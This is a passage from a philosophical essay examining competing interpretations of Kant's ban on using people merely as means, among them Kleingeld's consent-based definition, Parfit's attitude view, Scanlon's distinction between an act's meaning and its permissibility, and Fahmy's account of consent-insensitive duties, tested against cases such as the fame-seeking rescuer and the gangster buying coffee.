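| Arrest | No, according to Kleingeld | The question doesn't arise. | No |

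The definition gives the usual verdict in every case except the coats, though two of these verdicts depend on Kleingeld's disputed claims about who is using whom. It also protects the patient and the woman on the bridge without requiring us to work out first whether they could rationally agree to die, which is a considerable advantage over Parfit's principle.

The coats are a problem for Kleingeld's account, as they are for the simple consent test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein also raises a similar case against Kleingeld, in which someone stands in another person's shade. Moving the condition into the agent's reasoning doesn't help, because the person in the shade presumably wouldn't think she needed permission. Nor would the baker who reads his rival's prices, and he would go on reading them if his rival complained. We could clear these people only by saying that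 some uses don't need consent, and the definition makes no such exception.

### What the agent believes

Two tests that both require consent can disagree about the same case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein calls a test patient-focused if it depends on the situation of the person used, and agent-focused if it depends more on the user. In one case, a salesman threatens his office manager to get sales leads, but she takes the threat for a joke and gives her free and informed agreement. On a patient-focused test, her agreement shows that he isn't using her merely as a means. On Kleingeld's agent-focused test, he is, because he made the threat to get the leads whether she was willing or not.

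Schumski, who broadly accepts Kleingeld's approach according to Bagattini and colleagues, asks how far it goes. On what she calls the "radical" view, the agent need only believe that the other person consents. On the "moderate" view, that belief must also be true.

Kleingeld accepts the radical view and illustrates it with a medical researcher who is committed to using only people who consent. The researcher takes proper care, but one subject's mischievous identical twin gives consent in the subject's place. Kleingeld concludes that the researcher acts correctly and doesn't use the subject merely as a means.

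Another researcher cuts corners and experiments on people she believes haven't consented. They have in fact consented, but to her twin, who hasn't shared the records. This researcher does use her subjects merely as means, although they all consented.

These verdicts fit a common understanding of research ethics. Kleingeld notes that informed-consent rules require the researcher to follow procedures designed to ensure that people understand the study and take part voluntarily. A researcher who skips these procedures fails in her duty even if all her subjects turn out to be willing. But the subject whose twin impersonated her has still gone through an experiment without agreeing to it. On Kleingeld's account, the researcher hasn't wronged her, so her complaint must be against her sister.

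The example also seems to change Kleingeld's position. In 2020, Kleingeld described actual consent as necessary for avoiding mere use. The deceived researcher avoids mere use without actual consent, so Kleingeld now seems to require a proper effort to obtain consent instead.

This partly answers Kahn, who argued in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* that Kleingeld's account was patient-centred because it requires that the other person *have* the relevant information, rather than that the agent provide it. He also thought her account implied that a passenger uses a hypnotised taxi driver merely as a means, because the driver's consent is not genuine. After the 2024 reply, Kleingeld can say that the passenger does nothing wrong if the passenger has no reason to suspect hypnosis and would look for another taxi if the driver refused.

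The radical view could excuse too much if any sincere belief were enough. In Schumski's example, a man has sex with a woman he believes is genuinely consenting, though her visible discomfort ought to make him realise that she isn't. Kleingeld says he uses her merely as a means, because he is responsible for obtaining genuine consent and his false belief is his own fault. He may, for instance, have pressured her to say yes or failed to take her "no" seriously.

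This verdict is clearly right, but it adds a standard of care to the definition. A man can sincerely intend to have sex only with consent and still fail the test because he didn't pay enough attention. It will sometimes be hard to say how much attention is enough. A researcher might explain a study properly to a patient who nods throughout but seems tired, and careful people could disagree about whether the researcher should come back the next day.

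Kleingeld's account deals well with the slaveholder whose upbringing taught him that slaves are content to serve. His belief could clear him under Kerstein's combined test if his background made the belief reasonable, but by Kleingeld's definition he uses his slaves merely as means, however sincere he is, because he would make them work if they refused.

### Saving a life to become famous

Kleingeld herself raises the hardest case for her account. A man who cares nothing for other people roams the parks looking for someone to resuscitate, because he wants to be famous as a hero. He finds a collapsed jogger and saves her life. Kleingeld accepts that he uses her merely as a means, because he uses her for his own glory without making this depend on her agreement.

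If using people merely as means is always wrong, it seems that he shouldn't revive her, although a kinder passer-by should. But if he may revive her, it seems that people may sometimes use others merely as means, which Kant said they must never do.

Kleingeld's answer relies on Kant's example of a shopkeeper who charges children the regular price out of self-interest rather than honesty. Kant says the shopkeeper's conduct accords with duty, even though he doesn't act from duty. Kleingeld argues that we should likewise judge the rescuer's outward act separately from his maxim. The rescuer may give CPR because doing so accords with duty, but it is wrong for him to act on a maxim of self-interest that leaves no room for the jogger's consent.

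Kleingeld says he even violates the duty of beneficence, though she admits this sounds odd when he is saving a life. For Kant, beneficence is a duty to adopt a maxim of helping others, and this man would leave people to die by the roadside if reviving them brought him no fame.

The distinction removes the contradiction, but the shopkeeper isn't a perfect parallel. In the *Groundwork*, Kant uses him to show that an act can accord with duty and still have no moral worth. Lacking moral worth is a smaller failing than violating a strict prohibition. Kleingeld therefore also needs to claim that the shopkeeper's maxim is impermissible, for which she refers to the *Metaphysics of Morals*.

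Her answer also changes how people can use the prohibition to guide their actions. The rescuer ought to revive the jogger because she needs help, but if he can't bring himself to care about her in time, he ought to revive her anyway. In that situation, he can use the prohibition to identify what is wrong with his reasons, but not to decide whether to revive her.

### From maxims to outward acts

If the prohibition applies to maxims, it isn't obvious how it can rule out theft or killing regardless of the agent's maxim. Kant doesn't explain, for any of his formulas, how to get from judging maxims to prohibiting outward acts. In 2024, Kleingeld proposed, somewhat tentatively by her own account, that an outward act is contrary to duty if nobody can perform it without using someone merely as a means.

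Kleingeld's example is transplanting organs from an unsuspecting healthy person into several patients who need them. One surgeon might do this to save as many lives as possible, and another for the money. Both use the victim merely as a means because they take the organs without asking, so we can condemn the act without knowing more about their maxims. The same reasoning rules out overcharging children and stealing, and it explains why charging the regular price accords with duty. It doesn't rule out CPR, because a rescuer who cares about the jogger can give it without using her merely as a means.

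The rule conflicts with what Kleingeld says about the deceived researcher. Suppose a healthy man goes into hospital for tests, and his twin has forged his consent to donate a kidney. A careful surgeon believes the consent is genuine and removes the kidney. By Kleingeld's reasoning about the researcher, the surgeon doesn't use the man merely as a means. So a surgeon can take an organ from an unsuspecting healthy person without using him merely as a means, and the rule as stated doesn't rule this out.

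Kleingeld could repair the rule by asking whether anyone who knew the relevant facts could perform the act without using someone merely as a means. Nobody could knowingly take the man's kidney without his consent and pass her test. The repair is small, but it means we can't judge the act without considering an agent's state of mind.

It also makes the mistake about the coats more serious. Anyone who knowingly uses pedestrians as a guide to the weather without asking them seems to use them merely as means, whatever her maxim. The rule implies that looking at their coats is itself contrary to duty. Kleingeld says that only the rescuer's reasoning is at fault, but she can't say the same about the observer.

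### Wrongs that don't involve using anyone

Schumski's example of reckless driving raises a different problem. Someone who speeds for fun isn't using the people he endangers, so he doesn't use them merely as means. Yet the duty not to drive recklessly seems strict, and in the *Groundwork* Kant associates violations of strict duties to others with using them merely as means. The duty to help others, by contrast, leaves people some choice about when and how to help. Schumski doubts that Kleingeld's account can explain why the duty not to drive recklessly leaves no such choice.

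Kleingeld replies that this choice exists only for people who have adopted the maxim of helping. They can decide whom to help and how, but they can't decide to be indifferent to others. Speeding for fun requires an impermissible maxim, and acting on such a maxim is always wrong. The driver therefore violates the positive half of the formula, though not the prohibition on mere use.

This works for speeding *for fun*, because the description already includes the driver's reason. An ambulance driver may go just as fast through the same streets. Kleingeld's answer doesn't settle whether driving at that speed is wrong in itself. To decide that, we would have to look at the danger to other people and the need for haste.

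Sensen makes a similar point with the examples of a mine owner whose runoff poisons a neighbour's well and a person who bumps into people while hurrying across a market square. He thinks an account that condemns only deliberate use is too narrow. For Kleingeld, the verdict in both cases depends on what the person had in mind, and she readily accepts that the prohibition covers only some wrongs. This is convincing as a reading of Kant, but the neighbour may reasonably care more about the harm done to her than about which half of the formula the mine owner violated.

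Sensen uses the example of a "quick thinker" to argue that using people merely as means can be right. This man moves other people's bodies around for his own purposes, without their consent, in a way that happens to benefit them. Sensen thinks he acts rightly, but Kleingeld thinks his outward act is contrary to duty, however well it turns out, because he should have asked for their consent.

Kleingeld says that the fame-seeking rescuer's outward act accords with duty and the quick thinker's doesn't, although both act out of self-interest, neither asks for consent, and the people they use are better off. The difference is that the jogger can't answer, whereas nothing in Sensen's story prevents the quick thinker from asking. Kleingeld allows that if there had been no time to ask, one could perhaps argue that the quick thinker was entitled to presume consent.

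### Emergencies

Kleingeld introduced presumed consent in 2024 because Schumski had objected that she should address the jogger's missing consent directly. Rescuers may rely on the presumption unless there is evidence against it, such as a living will that rejects resuscitation.

An agent-focused account can accommodate this apparent exception to the requirement of actual consent more easily than the simple consent test can. A rescuer who would stop if he found a living will lets the jogger's wishes limit what he does, as far as he can discover them, while a rescuer who would ignore the document does not, even if both press on her chest in the same way.

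The presumption covers only what the jogger would plausibly want. The man who hopes to become famous may presume that she wants CPR, but not that she wants to help make him famous. Kleingeld says it would not accord with duty for him to post pictures of her lying unconscious with his hands on her chest. If he wants to use the pictures, he can wait until she wakes up and ask.

Kleingeld doesn't argue for the presumption of consent in full, and it needs limits. A nephew might be sure that his uncle would let him keep a loan, but this doesn't entitle him to deceive his uncle, because he could simply ask. Her remark about the quick thinker suggests that people may presume consent only when there is no time to obtain it. The stakes for the person who can't answer must also matter, since nobody may borrow an unconscious man's car just to reach the shops before they close.

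In a harder case from Kerstein, a physician gives an unconscious patient an experimental treatment as part of a study. On Kleingeld's account, she may presume his consent to the treatment but not to the study, so she has to ask him about the study when he wakes up.

This fits Kleingeld's account well, because the physician can make the research depend on an answer she doesn't have yet. But it works only for uses she can undo. She can delete a patient's data, but if she takes extra blood purely for the study while he is unconscious, his later refusal comes too late. And if the patient dies without waking up, he will never give an answer, so Kleingeld's definition seems to require the physician to leave his results out of the study, even if they would help save the next patient.

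## Whether the agent's attitude matters, and whether failing a test is always wrong

Kleingeld's definition depends on one feature of the agent's reasoning, whether he makes his use of the other person conditional on her consent. Some philosophers take "merely" more literally and consider his whole attitude to her. They hold that he uses her merely as a means if he sees her as nothing but a tool.

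### Seeing someone as a tool

On Parfit's "rough definition", which Kerstein quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we use someone merely as a means if we use her and also see her as a mere instrument, disregarding her interests and her moral claims on us and being ready to do to her whatever would serve our purposes best. To apply this definition, we need to know both what the agent does to her and what he would have done if something else had suited him better.

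Parfit explains this with two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses whatever methods produce the best data, however much pain they cause, while the other uses less effective methods because they are painless. Both use the animals, but only the first uses them merely as means. She does so even when she happens to run a painless experiment, because she would have caused any amount of pain if it had been slightly more convenient.

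The limits an agent observes needn't be good ones. In the 1930s, bandits held up a boat carrying Parfit's mother along a Chinese river. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to lose her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Parfit thinks they didn't treat her merely as a means, even if they acted wrongly.

Robert Audi's definition says more about motives. As quoted by Walden, in *Means, Ends, and Persons*, a review of Audi's 2016 book of that name, it has three parts:

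- The agent does something to a person in order to achieve a further end, and sees her as instrumental to it.
- Nothing about the action except its usefulness motivates him, and he is disposed not to acquire any other concern.
- Typically, certain kinds of constraint are absent.

The second part distinguishes using someone *merely* as a means from using them *solely* as a means. A commuter may think of her bus driver solely as a way of getting to work. But if he clutched his chest and gasped, she would probably want to help him, so she doesn't use him merely as a means.

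The bandits are harder to classify. If they kept to their rule without caring at all about the passengers, they would meet Audi's first two conditions. Whether they would meet the third is unclear, because it holds only "typically" and doesn't specify which constraints count. Walden presumes that moral constraints count, such as honesty and not injuring people, but that the house rules of a club for sadists don't. The bandits' rule of stealing only half falls somewhere between these.

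### The gangster and the restrained promiser

Parfit imagines a gangster who buys a cup of coffee. He treats the barista as he would a vending machine, and he pays only because robbing her isn't worth the trouble. He uses her merely as a means by Parfit's definition, and seemingly by Audi's, but he does nothing wrong in paying for his coffee.

Parfit makes the same point by altering Kant's example. Kant says that a man who intends to make a lying promise wants to use someone merely as a means. We could say the same of a man who intends to *keep* a promise, if he cares only about what he will get out of it. Both men have the same attitude, so it can't be what makes the lie wrong.

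The definitions also miss wrongs that Kant meant to include. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein describes a false promiser who has some scruples. He wouldn't murder the lender's family for money, and he wouldn't make the promise if it were likely to bankrupt the lender. He therefore doesn't treat the lender in whatever way suits him, and he has some non-instrumental concern for the lender. By Parfit's and Audi's definitions, he doesn't seem to use the lender merely as a means, but Kant would say that he does.

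These definitions do best on the standard cases that consent tests handle badly. Someone who checks the pedestrians' coats would normally help a pedestrian who slipped on the ice, so she doesn't use them merely as means. But to judge the mugger or the surgeon, we need to know more about their characters. If the surgeon would gladly have given his own organs had they been suitable, he may not be using his patient merely as a means when he kills him.

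Parfit accepts this kind of result and argues for it with a case called Accident, in which a machine is about to kill a man. The man can save his life by destroying one of a woman's fingers, but he would still be completely paralysed. If he also destroys a second finger, he will be unharmed. He destroys only one and accepts the paralysis, because he believes that only saving a life could justify such an injury. Someone who saw the woman as a mere tool would have destroyed both.

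Now suppose the threat of paralysis disappears before he acts, so he destroys one finger without giving up anything for her sake. Parfit thinks this can't mean he treats her merely as a means, because he would have accepted paralysis to spare her second finger. By the same reasoning, a bystander who drops White from the bridge doesn't treat her merely as a means if he would have thrown himself in front of the train instead, had that been possible.

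The argument is convincing about the ordinary meaning of "mere tool", but much less so about Kant. Kant tells us the borrower's maxim, but not what else the borrower would be willing to do to the lender. He still expects the borrower to see at once that he would be using the lender merely as a means. So for Kant, "merely" must describe how the borrower uses the lender on this occasion. A Kantian can say something similar about Accident, where the man limits how much he takes from the woman but doesn't let her decide whether he takes anything.

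### Adding harm

Parfit looked for a principle that would condemn some cases of treating people merely as means without condemning the gangster's purchase. In his 2002 lectures, he first suggested that it is wrong to harm people, without their consent, in any way that treats them merely as means. The gangster's purchase doesn't violate this principle, because paying for coffee doesn't harm the barista.

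But suppose the gangster can save his child's life only by bruising a stranger's leg, causing her mild, brief pain. Most people would let any other parent do this. The gangster sees the stranger as a tool, so the principle forbids him to do it. If we apply the principle only to self-interested acts, he may save his child, but he may not save himself by inflicting even the slightest harm. Parfit concludes that the ban on mere use should cover only attitudes. He thinks we should decide which harmful acts are wrong by asking whether the harm is necessary for some good aim and proportionate to it.

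Parfit returned to the problem in *On What Matters*, where one version of the principle also forbids coming close to treating someone merely as a means. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people come close if they use someone and give "too little weight" to her well-being or moral claims. This would cover the restrained promiser, but only once we have decided how much weight the lender's claims deserve.

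Another version forbids mere use, or coming close to it, when the act is also likely to harm the person. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013), a blog post, objects with the example of an egoist who inflicts a small harm on a consenting parent to prevent a much greater harm to the parent's child. He does the right thing for a selfish reason, but the principle forbids his act. Parfit raised a very similar objection in 2002 with the bruised leg example.

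The post suggests asking instead whether an act is *compatible* with fully appreciating the other person as an end in herself. This handles the gangster case well, because someone who fully appreciated the barista would also pay for the coffee, so the gangster's act is permissible whatever he thinks of her. But as the post admits, it is less clear what full appreciation requires, and utilitarians could interpret it in their own way.

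### Meaning and permissibility

T. M. Scanlon offers a general theory of why the gangster's attitude doesn't make his act wrong. Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, considers the common belief that the bombers' different aims make terrorist bombing morally different from tactical bombing that kills just as many civilians. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains that Scanlon thinks such beliefs confuse whether an agent may perform an action with whether he took the right considerations into account when deciding. Scanlon, in *Intention and Permissibility*, describes the distinction as one between using a principle to guide action and using it afterwards to appraise how someone decided what to do.

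Scanlon uses an act's "meaning" for the significance of the agent's willingness to act for the reasons he does. Suppose a Mafioso pays for a meal only because he feels like showing off. He owes his host the money, so paying is permissible, but the meaning of his act is that he gives no weight to the host's needs and entitlements. For Scanlon, then, an act can be faulty in its meaning because it fails to treat someone as an end in herself, yet still be permissible.

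Intentions sometimes matter indirectly. Suppose a man pretends to care about a rich relative's health because he hopes to benefit from her will. He acts wrongly, but Scanlon would explain this by a more basic requirement not to mislead people.

Scanlon's main argument is that permissibility applies only to options we can choose between. The Mafioso can choose whether to pay, but he can't simply choose what to see as a reason for paying. Lillehammer replies that we choose our means in a similar way, by judging that there is enough reason to adopt them. If this kind of judgment rules out free choice, nothing we do as a means to an end could be impermissible.

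Lillehammer also argues that the intention behind an act can partly determine what kind of act it is. Suppose someone tells a man's friends, in front of him, that the judges threw him out of a talent competition in disgust. The story is true and would have come out eventually, but the speaker tells it purely to humiliate him. Lillehammer thinks calling this a deliberate humiliation is enough to explain why it is wrong. That seems right, but it doesn't help much with the gangster, because paying for coffee is the same kind of act whether or not the customer respects the barista.

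Barbara Herman goes further. According to course notes from Pomona College, she holds that the gangster acted wrongly when he handed over the money. She thinks people can have a duty to act from good motives, because motives come from reasoning and people can control how they reason. One of her examples is an emergency doctor whose rule is to treat white patients first. On one shift, the most badly injured patients all happen to be white, so he treats the right people in the right order. Many people will agree that he still does something wrong.

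The notes suggest a way to test such claims. If an act was wrong, the agent should have done something else. Nobody thinks the gangster should have kept his money or the doctor should have treated other patients. But Herman believes they should have done something else, presumably pay because the money was owed and treat patients according to their injuries.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first seems. Everyone accepts that the gangster must pay and that his reasons are bad. Kleingeld, who regards the fame-seeking rescuer as a variation on the gangster, can say that the gangster's payment accords with duty but his maxim doesn't. The gangster then isn't a counterexample to Kant, provided that Kant's prohibition applies to maxims. The example does refute the view that the prohibition rules out every outward act done with the wrong attitude.

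Audi's position has elements of both views. He considers a man who treats another man's wound only to win his trust and defraud him later. Walden reports that Audi calls this prima facie wrong, partly because it shows a reprehensible character and partly because it exposes the victim to a risk of harm. Cullity (2025) explains in *Motives, Manners, Reasons and Consequences* that Audi, in a later book, makes the action itself the target of moral obligation and uses motives to evaluate the agent. The manner of acting matters in judging both the action and the agent. So we can say that the gangster does nothing wrong by paying but would do something wrong if he threw the coins on the floor for the barista to pick up.

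### A shoved mugger and a million lives

It's also unclear whether failing a test that doesn't depend on attitudes is always wrong. Some of these tests imply that the man who escapes by shoving one mugger into another uses the mugger he shoves merely as a means, but few people think he acts wrongly.

The other difficult case has much higher stakes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein asks whether we may use one person to save a million from nuclear conflagration without giving her any say. Parfit has a similar example, in which a power station is about to explode and the only way to prevent it is to kill an innocent woman named Green, who is underground and would survive the explosion. In the table, I assume that we use Green to stop the explosion, rather than just remove her as an obstacle.

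| Test | Does the victim use the mugger merely as a means? | Do we use Green merely as a means? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible consent | Yes. The mugger can't prevent the shove by refusing. | Yes. She has no say. |
| Kerstein's combined test | Not shown, because of the exception for defence. | Yes, unless she would give up her life for the million. |
| Parfit's rational consent | Probably not. A bruise matters less than the victim's escape. | No. She has sufficient reason to agree. |
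| Kleingeld's definition, read literally | Yes. The victim doesn't make the shove depend on consent. | Yes. We don't make the killing depend on consent. |
| Parfit's attitude definition | Only if the victim sees him as a mere tool. | Only if we see her as a mere tool. |

One response is to build an exception for defence into the test. The simplest version exempts people who use someone to prevent mere use. Because it doesn't require the person they use to be an attacker, it would also exempt a victim who escaped by shoving an innocent passer-by into the muggers. The exception in Kerstein's combined test avoids this by allowing people to use only someone who is himself using others. Green isn't using anybody, so nobody can use the exception to justify killing him.

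Kerstein's other response is to treat mere use as a pro tanto wrong, which always counts against an act but can be outweighed. He writes, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that mere use "might not be wrong all things considered", depending on the circumstances. Killing Green could then be permissible despite a very strong moral reason against it. This view fits the case well, since anyone who killed her would presumably owe her family an explanation and whatever amends were possible.

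The pro tanto reading fits the mugger case badly. If the victim's shove were a pro tanto wrong, the victim would have done something to the mugger that other reasons had to outweigh. But most people would say that the mugger has no complaint at all. This may be why Kerstein's account needs an exception for defence as well as a pro tanto reading.

The pro tanto reading also makes the prohibition less definite. If a million lives can outweigh the wrong and five can't, we need some idea of where the threshold lies, and the tests for mere use don't provide one. The reviewer also objects that Kerstein leaves open the possibility of genuine moral dilemmas, in which a person acts wrongly whatever he does. For Kant, the formula is a principle of practical rationality, and the reviewer thinks such principles can't conflict with themselves in this way.

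In a 2016 article, *Appropriately Using People Merely as a Means*, Alexander Guerrero argues that mere use isn't always wrong. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he understands mere use much as Parfit does. On that understanding, his claim goes further than Kerstein's. The gangster does nothing wrong by paying, so there is no wrong for other considerations to outweigh.

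Finally, one can keep the ban absolute, as Kant did. Kleingeld also presents it as absolute, although she postpones the objections to this in her 2020 article. Her definition implies that we may not kill Green. Some philosophers outside the Kantian tradition would agree. Parfit cites Judith Thomson's view that people have absolute rights not to be killed or seriously injured, however many lives killing or injuring them would save, though Thomson notes that some people get nervous when the numbers are very large.

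Parfit keeps an absolute ban too, but only on regarding people as mere tools. This ban is easy to accept because it doesn't forbid killing Green or White if the killer has the right attitude. *The Permissibility of Deterrence* goes further and argues that the most plausible statement of the Formula of Humanity doesn't mention treating people merely as means.

### When a permissible act is a counterexample

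The choice between these positions affects how we test a criterion. Many objections describe a case in which a criterion implies that an agent uses another person merely as a means, even though the agent does nothing wrong. They conclude that the criterion is mistaken, because mere use is always wrong. Someone who denies that mere use is always wrong can accept the other premises and keep the criterion.

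For example, a defender of possible consent could admit that the man who lies to save the witness from Brown uses her merely as a means. Saving her life easily outweighs the wrong of deceiving her. The lie would therefore be a counterexample if the ban on mere use were absolute, but not if mere use is only a pro tanto wrong.

The same defence is less convincing for the surprise party, because a birthday is hardly reason enough to justify a serious wrong. The defender would have to say that mere use is sometimes a very minor wrong. The defence fails for the competitor, who has no urgent moral reason to win a tennis title and whose opponent has no complaint for such a reason to outweigh. So Kerstein can consistently hold that mere use is sometimes permissible and still object that the end-sharing test implies a moral reason against competing where there is none.

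If mere use needn't count against an act at all, even the competitor is no longer a counterexample. We could still ask whether it sounds right to say that she is "just using" her opponent, but this is a much weaker check on a criterion. Kerstein suspects that people ordinarily mean several overlapping things by "just using" someone.

If treating someone merely as a means is always wrong, as Kleingeld holds, then a single permissible act that meets her criterion for it refutes the criterion. So she can't excuse the person who looks at pedestrians' coats by saying that the wrong is small or that staying warm outweighs it. She has to show that looking at the coats isn't using the pedestrians, or that they have somehow consented.

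## Whether the prohibition can be applied without already knowing our duties

Under most of the tests, we are supposed to find out first whether someone is using another person merely as a means and, if he is, conclude that he wrongs her. But several tests have had to rely on ideas about what people are entitled to. Consent tests, for instance, give the wrong answer about the pedestrians' coats because nobody needs permission to look at a coat. Perhaps we have to know what we owe people before we can tell whether we are using them merely as means.

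### Schopenhauer, Allison and Wood

Doubts about the prohibition go back at least to the first half of the nineteenth century, when the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer complained that Kantians kept repeating it to save themselves further thought. He called it an "exceedingly vague, indefinite assertion" that people had to explain and modify every time they applied it.

Schopenhauer gave the example of a murderer lawfully condemned to death. He thought criminal law exists only to deter, so a state that executes the murderer uses his life as a means to public security. Schopenhauer concluded that the state has every right to use this man as a mere means.

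The example is a weaker objection than Schopenhauer thought. He left out "merely" when he quoted Kant's principle, as if it banned treating people as means at all. He defended the execution by arguing that the murderer, as a citizen, had pledged his life in return for the state's protection. If that were true, the murderer would have agreed to the arrangement, and a Kantian could say that the state therefore doesn't use him merely as a means. Kant himself allowed punishment to be useful, but he says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that a court must find someone punishable before anyone considers what good his punishment might do for other people.

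Still, the example supports the charge of vagueness. Neither philosopher can decide whether the state wrongly uses the condemned man without first deciding whether the state may punish him.

Henry Allison remarks that the formula as a whole resembles an exhortation more than a practical guide. Allen Wood objects specifically to its closing words, the ban on mere use. Kleingeld reports that Wood thinks people make "far too much" of this ban, that nobody can derive concrete duties from it, and that it "plays no role whatever" in the content of the formula. On his view, that content comes entirely from the command to treat humanity as an end.

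Kleingeld answers that Kant would then have had no reason to divide his four examples into pairs, since all four people fail to promote humanity as an end. Kant also kept using the prohibition after the *Groundwork*. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he appeals to it when he explains why some dealings require a contract and when he discusses the duty to respect other people.

This refutes the claim that the prohibition plays no role, but it doesn't show that anyone can use it to discover a duty. The phrase "merely as a means" may work like the word "theft". "Theft" picks out a real class of wrongs, different from assault or fraud, but we can't tell whether someone has committed it until we know who owns what.

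### Force that Kant permits

Pallikkathayil argues for something close to this in *Deriving Morality from Politics* (2010). She starts with the possible-consent test, which condemns acts that depend on force, coercion or deception. But she finds at least four situations in which Kant permits force:

- People who have no chance of establishing a state may defend themselves and their possessions.
- People may compel others to leave the "state of nature", Kant's term for life without common laws, and join them under a government.
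- The police may stop crimes.
- Officials may punish criminals.

So the test can't be what Kant meant. Pallikkathayil also thinks any ethical theory that ruled out all such acts would be badly mistaken.

O'Neill may have a reply. Fahmy notes in *Never Merely as a Means* that O'Neill says people who can dissent can require someone to modify his plan, to drop it, "or to override the dissent". A police officer who hears a suspect's objection and overrides it in the name of the law might then leave him room to dissent, whereas a kidnapper ignores what his victim says. Fahmy replies that O'Neill never explains what overriding involves, and that the idea conflicts with her claim that people can dissent only if they can avert or modify what is happening. The natural explanation of the difference between overriding and ignoring an objection is that the officer has authority and the kidnapper has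 none. But then the officer's authority is what distinguishes the two cases, since neither the suspect nor the victim can prevent anything by refusing.

On Pallikkathayil's own criterion, people treat someone merely as a means if they violate her rights or express a denial of her equal standing. Kahn explains that this connects morality with politics because, on Kant's theory, our rights are indefinite, and nobody can properly enforce them, until we live under common laws. So if violating someone's rights is treating her merely as a means, we can't fully work out what counts as mere use without consulting the laws of a state.

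Rights might be indefinite, for example, when two families farm on either side of a stream in a country without a government. Each sincerely believes that it may take as much water as it needs, but in a dry summer there isn't enough for both. Neither family can settle the matter by announcing a rule, because it would then be imposing its own choice on the other. *Force and Freedom* (Ripstein 2009) calls this the problem of unilateral choice. Somebody has to make, apply and enforce laws. Each task involves choices, and a theory of authority must reconcile the power to make those choices with the freedom of the people they bind. Kant explains how this is possible when he discusses property, but Ripstein argues that Kant's solution applies to all political authority.

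A family that draws water from a channel its neighbours dug is using their labour, but whether it uses them merely as means may therefore depend on what a legislature or court has decided. That is plausible for water, copyright or the use of personal data, but much less so for the mugging, since a passer-by has a claim against a man who points a gun at her even without a statute. Schopenhauer rejected Kant's premise altogether, holding that people can have complete property rights without a state.

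Pallikkathayil can answer that the mugger also meets the other half of her criterion, because he acts as if the passer-by's say over her own body counted for nothing. This half matters most where the law is unjust. Slave codes gave enslaved people few rights for their masters to violate, but every master expressed a denial of their equal standing. In these serious cases, however, the verdict depends on an idea of equal standing that the law didn't make definite and even contradicted, so politics can't supply all the moral content the criterion needs.

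### What the officer has to know

The arrest is easier to explain on this approach than on any test of consent. A convict who escaped after a fair trial has no right to be at liberty, so an officer doesn't violate his rights by taking him back to prison. She doesn't deny his equal standing either, because, as Kleingeld observes, holding criminals legally accountable is consistent with their status as persons. If the officer beats the convict after he has surrendered, she violates a right he still has. If she frames an innocent man to prevent riots, the arrest itself violates his rights.

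The officer may also hope that the arrest will deter others, a purpose that caused problems for Kerstein's combined test. If rights settle the matter, this purpose makes no difference as long as she was entitled to arrest him anyway. This agrees with what Kant says about the usefulness of punishment.

But the officer has to know more than what the law says. In the 1850s, American marshals lawfully arrested people who had escaped from slavery. If legal authority were enough, the marshals wouldn't have been using those people merely as means. Fahmy avoids this conclusion by basing an officer's authority on a legitimate role, and Pallikkathayil could again appeal to equal standing. Either way, the officer needs some idea of which laws she may enforce before she can apply the prohibition to her own actions.

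### Duties that consent can and cannot cancel

Fahmy offers the fullest account of this kind, and it applies only to people who are being used. On this account, one person uses another merely as a means if and only if he uses her as a means and, in doing so, violates a duty he owes her. Fahmy divides these duties into two kinds, borrowing a distinction from the legal theorist Victor Tadros's *Wrongs and Crimes* (2016).

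A duty is consent-sensitive if the person to whom we owe it can release us from it by consenting. We owe a neighbour a duty not to take her ladder, but if she agrees to lend it, we don't wrong her by taking it. Duties not to touch people or operate on them are usually consent-sensitive too. A duty is consent-insensitive if the other person can't release us from it, so we wrong her by violating it even if she genuinely agrees.

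The lender in Kant's example can release the borrower from the duty not to take his money, but he agrees only to a loan, and the borrower doesn't intend to repay him. Fahmy thinks consent tests have seemed so attractive because they generalise from this one example, in which consent happens to be decisive. She would expect them to work well for theft, assault and fraud, and to fail where no duty is involved or where the duty doesn't depend on consent.

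Kant's wording gives her some support, because he introduces the false promise as a case of a duty to others. He therefore had a duty in mind when he mentioned that the lender cannot agree, though this doesn't prove that the duty comes first in his argument.

On Fahmy's account, using someone wrongfully counts as mere use only if the user wrongs that person. Fahmy considers a woman who lends a man her property, knowing that he will use it to deceive somebody. She ought to refuse, but her consent is effective, so he neither steals from her nor wrongs her. Only the victim of the deception has a complaint against him. He therefore uses the lender to do something wrong, but he doesn't use her merely as a means.

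### Killing and ridicule by agreement

To show that some duties don't depend on consent, Fahmy challenges the old legal maxim that nobody wrongs a person who has consented. Few people accept the maxim without exceptions, but it is hard to say what the exceptions are. Peter Schaber, for example, thinks that exploiting people wrongs them even if they agree, and suggests that the same is true of degrading, torturing and killing them. Fahmy objects that Schaber gives no general way to identify such duties, which makes his list look arbitrary.

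Tadros's more systematic proposal depends on what people owe themselves. If it would be wrong for a woman to harm herself for some goal, her consent doesn't make it right for someone else to harm her for that goal.

Fahmy combines this with Kant's view that people have dignity because of their capacity for morality. She suggests that someone violates a duty to himself if he harms that capacity, or if he repudiates his standing as a being above all things and equal to all other people. This leads to an argument about killing:

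1. A man who kills himself for the sake of some optional goal destroys the capacity that gives him dignity, so he violates a duty to himself and uses himself merely as a means.
2. If it is wrong for him to kill himself for that goal, he can't make it right for someone else to kill him for it.
3. Someone who kills him for that goal therefore uses him merely as a means, even if he genuinely agreed.

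A promoter who stages fights to the death, and is sincerely committed to accepting only volunteers, passes Kleingeld's test. But on Fahmy's account, he uses the fighters merely as means, because they have no power to permit their own killing for entertainment.

Fahmy also suspects that Kleingeld reaches the right verdict about the genocidal dictator for the wrong reason. Kleingeld holds that the dictator wrongs the utilitarian volunteer because she would have experimented on him even if he had not volunteered. Fahmy thinks we should also ask whether anyone can authorise painful and dangerous experiments on himself that offer him no benefit.

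Fahmy's conclusion about killing doesn't rule out all assisted dying. Kant describes a man bitten by a rabid dog who kills himself for fear of harming others when he goes mad, and leaves open whether the man did wrong. Fahmy takes this as a sign that people about to lose their rational capacities may be in a different position from someone who just wants to escape suffering.

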